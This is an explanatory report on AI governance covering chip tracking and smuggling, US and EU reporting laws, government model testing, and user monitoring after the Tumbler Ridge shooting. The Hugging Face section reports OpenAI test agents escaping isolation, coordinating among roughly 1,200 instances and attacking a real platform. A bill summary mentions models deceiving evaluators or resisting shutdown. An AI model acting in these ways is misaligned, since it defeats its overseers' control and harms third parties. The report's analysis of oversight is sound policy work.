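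Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, power data, spies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The proposal includes these older chips on the grounds that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, however small a share of the total they are. Some other plans would track only new chips, on the theory that these will soon far outnumber the old. Registration would not be voluntary under the proposal, because each power would assume that the other was hiding some chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on them could later replace some of the visits.

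Limits on hardware don't stop people from finding better ways to use it. The proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 432 do now. The treaty would have to restrict people to less than one chip each to compensate. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest forbidden research.

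This part of the treaty does involve watching people. The proposal expects that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check what they work on. That is far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon would watch, but states would still be monitoring named scientists because of what they know. The proposal concedes that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that it would be worse for one to ten people to hold unrivalled power, which superintelligence might give them on the present course. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near will find this argument much less persuasive.

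Verification is meant to catch secret violations. If a state openly broke the treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. They might not have long to act, because the state would still have its chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories could give them a decade or more, but the proposal leaves the hardware in place so people can keep using existing AI. The political will for any of this is missing, according to the proposal, which suggests starting with confidence-building measures.

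### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The obvious model is nuclear inspection, in which inspectors count material at declared sites and look for signs of undeclared ones. Most people never meet an inspector. The draft treaty follows this approach and also uses the American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent.

Chips would be easier to control than nuclear material in some ways. Many countries mine uranium, but only a few factories can make advanced chips. A chip can carry a cryptographic key that identifies it. Chips also become obsolete within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for many centuries.

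The comparison with uranium fails on what an inspector can measure. A sample of uranium shows how enriched it is, which distinguishes reactor fuel from weapons material. A chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so counting chips shows only what their owner could do. To find out what the owner is doing, the inspector must check the computation itself, which is much harder.

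The amount of computing that matters also falls by two-thirds every year, by the treaty's estimate, whereas the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity since the 1970s. An inventory can reveal missing plutonium, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the chips and the original file in place.

A treaty on AI chips would be more politically demanding than nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit them only by choice. A chip treaty would have to start by inspecting the two strongest powers. The arms agreements under which Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles are a closer precedent, but missiles earned no money, whereas AI data centres hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the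 world.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing so far to a test of hardware controls. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasted this with a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers had sent more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

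The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and formerly a major customer of Nvidia. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating whether it smuggled chips to China. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Megaspeed says it obeys export law and will cooperate with the authorities.

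The records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed conflict. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company in June 2025, but Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million, according to Freedom Bunker. Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the American government fell about 50,000 chips short. It traced other Nvidia hardware to a data centre in Shanghai, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had first shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

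No court has ruled on any of this, and a chip that is missing from a disclosure is not necessarily in China. But the case is good evidence for a register, because the seller's account of where tens of thousands of chips had gone, the American government's account and the customs records all differed, and nobody noticed until journalists did. The case is weaker evidence for signal checks, since nobody has shown that Megaspeed's chips would have kept sending accurate replies.

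A tracking system can enforce a government's policy on chips only while the government has one. Nvidia maintains that the authorities and the press have found only an "insignificant" diversion of chips, tiny compared with the computing power China already has. Legal sales could have been much larger than this diversion. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200, the most advanced model allowed.

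### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would oblige exporters to make their chips traceable. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version proposed as an addition to the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible tracing methods and a year to require one for every exported AI chip. The requirement could be met with regular audits at the buyer's site, sworn statements by a reliable company that has kept control of the chips, or timed signals to a landmark server. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

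The amendment has wide exemptions. It does not cover chips inside the United States or chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. It does not direct officials to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, though exporters whose chips cannot report their location would still need another method, such as audits or sworn statements. Officials could waive the requirements if they judged that these were harming American competitiveness. The amendment would help the government find smuggled chips but not monitor what American developers do at home. Monitoring the whole industry would require extending it a great deal.

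"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence," a 2024 paper, argues that chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which can be copied and shared. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips, usually housed in large data centers that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Chips can also be counted, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Regulators could therefore track sales from a small number of suppliers to learn who has enough computing power to train such models.

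Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve adding the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the final 2027 defence package. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the final wording would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, so a company could comply without sending any timed signals.

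The Remote Access Security Act, which is separate from the three bills in the defence package, would give the Commerce Department authority over renting chips through the cloud. It passed the House in January 2026 and then stalled in the Senate, as Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. One bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese firms using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

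### Nvidia and the argument over backdoors

In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that it could not build what the Chip Security Act required, according to former staff members who spoke to Semafor. That August its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to unlock them, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

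China shared the suspicion, and its authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the security of its chips. Beijing has since denounced the bills as a way of turning trade and technology into weapons. Industry opponents argue that buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. That would also take those buyers out of any American monitoring system.

Supporters answer that a timed signal involves neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It shows roughly how far away a chip is and nothing about the data inside. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, overstates the bill's protections when it says the text "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause in Huizenga's version says only that nothing in the section directs the government to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works. It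 leaves the government's other powers untouched.

Nvidia's technical objection looks weaker than its worry about trust. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, says company representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But in December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in.

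On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits, and Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites itself. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delay. Nvidia also endorsed legislation to support the new rules on remote access, although in July it had warned that the Remote Access Security Act could have a material effect on its business.

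Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's industry-wide count, which includes other makers' chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. The scheme also relies on Nvidia and its customers to do the checking, and both lose money when a sale turns out to be illegal.

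Some supporters of tracking already want to go further. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, whereas the Chip Security Act would only locate it. That would make the controls much more effective and come close to the kill switch that Nvidia and China said they feared.

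## The case for watching the companies

Counting chips shows who could train a dangerous model. Usually only the developer knows whether it has trained one, how the model behaved in tests and what staff now use it for. There are few developers to ask. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten.

Governments already require large banks to file regular reports, submit to audits and let examiners see their books. The case for watching AI companies is that similar methods would work on this even smaller group of firms, and that governments could also get early access to new models. Ordinary users and most technology firms would not notice the supervision.

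### Why the company and not the model

Many AI laws apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure is becoming less useful. One reason is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

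The computation used to train a model is also getting harder to count. It is unclear whether the total should include work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or the computation that produced artificial training data. A company might also use a large model to discover a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design and stay under the threshold. Regulators could make rules for each of these cases, but different states might make different rules, and any rule would let companies work out how to stay just below the threshold.

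A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. That would avoid the arithmetic, but companies would have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring regulation on them.

Some of the danger also lies outside any single model. A company might let foreign spies steal an algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing theft and sabotage. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled agent that knows nothing about pathogens and the other is a weak model that knows a great deal about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a comparison with drugs and banks. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think an AI service with hundreds of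 millions of users is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

They therefore propose supervising any company that spends more than a certain amount on advanced AI research, and give $1 billion a year as an example. Company budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators can follow budgets without technical help. A high spending threshold would also spare small firms, as a high compute threshold would.

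This is a good argument about whom to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervision would work, since Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on what duties the companies should have. A spending threshold also wouldn't cover a thief who copies a model's weights, because the thief spends almost nothing on research, and it would be much less useful if dangerous models became cheap to train.

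Representative Pramila Jayapal has taken the comparison with banks further in a plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress itself, renewable every ten years. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

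### What a supervisor would see

Reports are the cheapest tool, and from them an authority can learn what the company already knows, sometimes within hours. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and the people writing the report decide how serious an event was.

Auditors can check a company's claims against its records, but what they learn depends on the standard they apply. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will pass a company that follows a weak plan. The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

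Inspectors or evaluators who work inside the company could see much more, including how staff treat a warning when a release date is close. They might also come to share the staff's views. Testers who examine a model before release don't have to rely on the company's description of it, but they find only what they think to look for. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of agents, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that older methods check only the final result. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by examining every step.

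Tests before release also come late. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and gives the government access for the last thirty days. The government would first see the model after five months of use. In that time the model might have written much of the company's software or helped design its own successor.

Fewer rules cover this stage than cover released products. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds that disclosure law does not cover the vast majority of information about companies' use of AI to automate AI research, so companies release it voluntarily and in part, or not at all. The paper recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks, but leave publication of the science voluntary. Under such a law, an authority would know that a company had a procedure for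 automated research, but not necessarily how fast the research was moving.

### The duties in force

The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

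These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to models on the European market, so companies could dispute whether they cover models used only internally.

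California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it largely decides for itself what counts as managing them well.

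SB 53 covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. The office gets the company's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

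Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an annual summary that names no company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will assess the developers and publish annual reports. Illinois has a closely related measure, SB 315. Federal legislators have said they might override it, along with the California and New York laws.

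The table compares the deadlines for reporting an incident in these laws and in three federal bills.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | European Commission's AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
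| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers | 72 hours | The state |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing harm | Commerce Department, which informs Congress |
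| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Companies whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the bank model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of companies. Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish a report on each new model they release and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents.

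"Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks from internal use. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company had followed its plan and whether the company's precautions were good enough. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

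This would fix many of the weaknesses in the California law, because the government would set minimum standards and somebody outside the company would see the evidence. The company would still hire its own verifier, but the government would license verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they remain independent of the industry. The bill also keeps the compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, but uses spending, as they suggest, to decide who has the heavier duties.

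The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower but would collect more kinds of warning. Developers would report thefts of weights and a model's attempts to deceive evaluators or resist being shut down. They would also report certain dangerous abilities before anyone had used them, including an unprompted ability to speed up AI research that could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Reports would also cover near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

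In return, the government could not use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a danger. A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million a day. The reports would stay secret. These protections would give companies less reason to withhold information, so the Commerce Department might learn more. But an official who read about gross negligence in a report would need independent evidence to penalise it, and the public might never hear of it.

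None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January must start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

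Trahan is already rewriting her proposal, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The new version would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she has published only a summary. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, objects to a patchwork of state rules and estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

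Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. That would address the largest gap in the current rules, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. CBS News reported in September, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, that OpenAI supports parts of the original bill, including independent audits. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

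### What companies have promised

For now, most outside checks on American developers depend on the developers' consent. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

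That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see internal use as it happens, which no existing American law guarantees to anyone outside the company. But the companies can limit what the evaluators see and can dismiss them, as the Associated Press points out, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner after a bad report.

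### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, shows how reporting duties might work in an emergency. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the platform. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

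According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. An official who relied on public statements would have learned of the attack from the victim, five days before learning who had probably caused it.

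Tighter reporting deadlines would not have helped much. If the deadlines had run from when OpenAI identified its agents, a report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, on 27 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act and on 4 August under SB 53's usual deadline. OpenAI's announcement came before all three. The more serious delay was the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in it. A requirement to monitor agents during tests, or an inspector with access to the logs, might have shortened that delay. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking rules on containing models.

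The law might not have required a report. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so the attack would probably qualify. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes some behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI could have tried to use this exception, since it had told the agents to look for weaknesses, but the test was not supposed to reach a real company.

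The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, has the clearest gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and it began inside a test.

The case gives some support to supervising companies. OpenAI's records contained the best evidence of what the agents had done, and METR could reconstruct their behaviour because OpenAI let it investigate. But METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began, which is much too late to stop an incident, although still soon enough to learn from one.

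Congress does not yet have a better source of information of its own. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus that intends to respond rapidly to incidents, but Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Those contacts may be good, but members can't compel the ones at AI companies to tell them about an incident.

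### The government's own testers

A government could depend less on the companies by testing their models itself. The American body for this is a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The centre receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, although the most capable developers are mostly American. A company that barely qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, more than 300 times the centre's budget. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the centre does not need to match that spending, but it has to hire from the same pool of experts.

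The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs both.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

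Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because the centre has stopped publishing its assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that the administration told the centre to stop days after the president signed an order on reviewing new models.

### A secret review and a nineteen-day shutdown

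That order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for developers to give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Participation is voluntary, and De Mooy argues that an executive order alone could not make it compulsory.

Companies nevertheless have reason to cooperate. That summer the government used an export-control order to take Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days. Hospitals, banks and other organisations that relied on the models learned without warning that the government could cut off an essential supplier. De Mooy objects that the government had published neither the criteria for such a decision nor a way to get the models reinstated. OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages over two weeks,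 at first only to selected organisations. About 100 organisations now have early access to new models under the process, and the government has not published how it chooses them.

De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects that this one depends on officials' discretion. She would let the government keep its tests secret but have it publish which abilities trigger a review, so that developers could predict whether their models would need one. Export rules once treated encryption similarly, stating the strength that needed a licence while the methods of assessment stayed classified. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly statistics. If the deadline for a review passed, the developer would automatically have permission to release the model, unless the government could cite a legal power to restrict it further.

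That last rule is risky because an understaffed reviewer might run out of time on a dangerous model. But without it, such a reviewer could hold up every model indefinitely, and nobody outside would know why. Her rule would also give the government a reason to pay for enough testers.

The FRONTIER Act would put many of these safeguards into law for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including one in internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing and challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy. A nineteen-day shutdown would fall well within these time limits, but the government would have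 had to justify it. The bill makes this the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the government might still be able to use export controls if it gave a different reason.

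## The case for watching the users

A government can inspect a company and test its model without learning what any customer will do with it. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help one person pass an exam and another plan an attack, and a tester who sees only the model can't tell the two apart. Any evidence of what a user intends is mostly in the conversation.

Agents make it even harder to monitor how AI is used. An owner can give an agent a goal in one sentence, and the agent may then send thousands of requests to other people's websites, whose operators each see only a small part of the work. Know-your-customer rules for computing power would identify the business that rents the chips, but not the people or agents using a model that runs on them. If much of the harm from AI arises in use, someone has to monitor that use, and the companies that sell access are the obvious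 candidates because they already keep the logs.

### How providers monitor conversations

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes what OpenAI does about users who seem to be planning to hurt someone:

1. Automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, flag conversations that may break the company's rules.
2. A small team trained on those rules reads the flagged conversations.
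3. The company can close the account.
4. If the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", the company tells the police.

A chatbot company that monitors its users runs a small version of Bostrom's panopticon. Software screens everyone and passes a few cases to human reviewers. But people can choose not to use a chatbot, and the company sets the threshold for calling the police.

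Users may not realise that someone else could read what they type. In May 2026 the privacy commissioners of Canada and three provinces found that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained early versions of ChatGPT. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*, the company had collected details of people's health and political views without valid consent. OpenAI promised to warn people who use the website without signing in that it may review their chats.

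### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal first reported that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. People suing the company say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police.

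Van Rootselaar also used a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts* summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which says it obtained her chat history. According to Mother Jones, she spent the months after the ban asking ChatGPT about firearms and explosives and writing fantasies about mass shootings. She also showed ChatGPT a photograph of a high-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and it complimented her work. If this is accurate, some concrete signs of preparation came after OpenAI thought it had removed her.

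On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. It discovered the second account only after her name became public.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He and his colleagues left the meeting disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation. Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 but would refer the same account to the police under its current rules (O'Leary, 2026). The new criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a date. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

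O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI started to relax its rule before the shooting. If the new rule was in force by then, a review of old bans would have brought this account up again. Global News asked when the changes took effect and did not report an answer.

Solomon seems to have seen this gap. In a call with Sam Altman on 4 March, he asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Altman agreed, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this when BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). In April, Altman published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities.

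### The fight over the records

Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have brought 41 lawsuits in California. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company has also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

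Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. That may help OpenAI's defence, but it also suggests that a monitoring system might get little warning, since someone planning an attack can send fewer messages and never name the target.

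The public has had to rely on both sides' accounts of what the messages contained. The Government of British Columbia (2026) calls them "explicit, flagged threats", and OpenAI says they fell short of its threshold. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

On 3 December federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the sealed material. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the parties to hide only one name and any practical instructions for making weapons. The unredacted complaints are due on 8 December, and the two sides must still agree on what to black out in the full logs. The order will let outsiders judge OpenAI's decision, but it also shows that a conversation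 a company keeps for safety reasons can end up in a public court file.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is pursuing the records separately, and in February asked OpenAI for its policies and details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behaviour, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI should have called the police.

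### A duty to report or a duty to explain

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national standard for when AI companies must report users. The first argument for a legal duty is that OpenAI had already intruded on Van Rootselaar's privacy, since its software had scanned the conversations and its staff had discussed them. A phone call would have intruded somewhat further, but it might have saved eight lives. OpenAI also based its decision not to call on a rule that it wrote itself and has since replaced. Solomon says that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

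The police might also know things that a company does not, as they may have in this case. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reports a claim by lawyers for an alleged co-conspirator that the police had seized Van Rootselaar's guns and returned them, and that she used one of them in the attack. The police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is true, a report from OpenAI would have reached a force that had good reason to take it seriously, but that had already had one warning and returned the guns.

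Michael Geist, who specialises in internet law at the University of Ottawa, argues against a duty to report in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He points out that almost everything people write now passes through a technology company, so a rule for chatbots would presumably extend to email and stored documents. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor their email and report on it. A low threshold for reporting would also expose innocent users to police investigations.

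He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of their reports to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones. He thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. From what he had heard in February, the process sounded reasonable.

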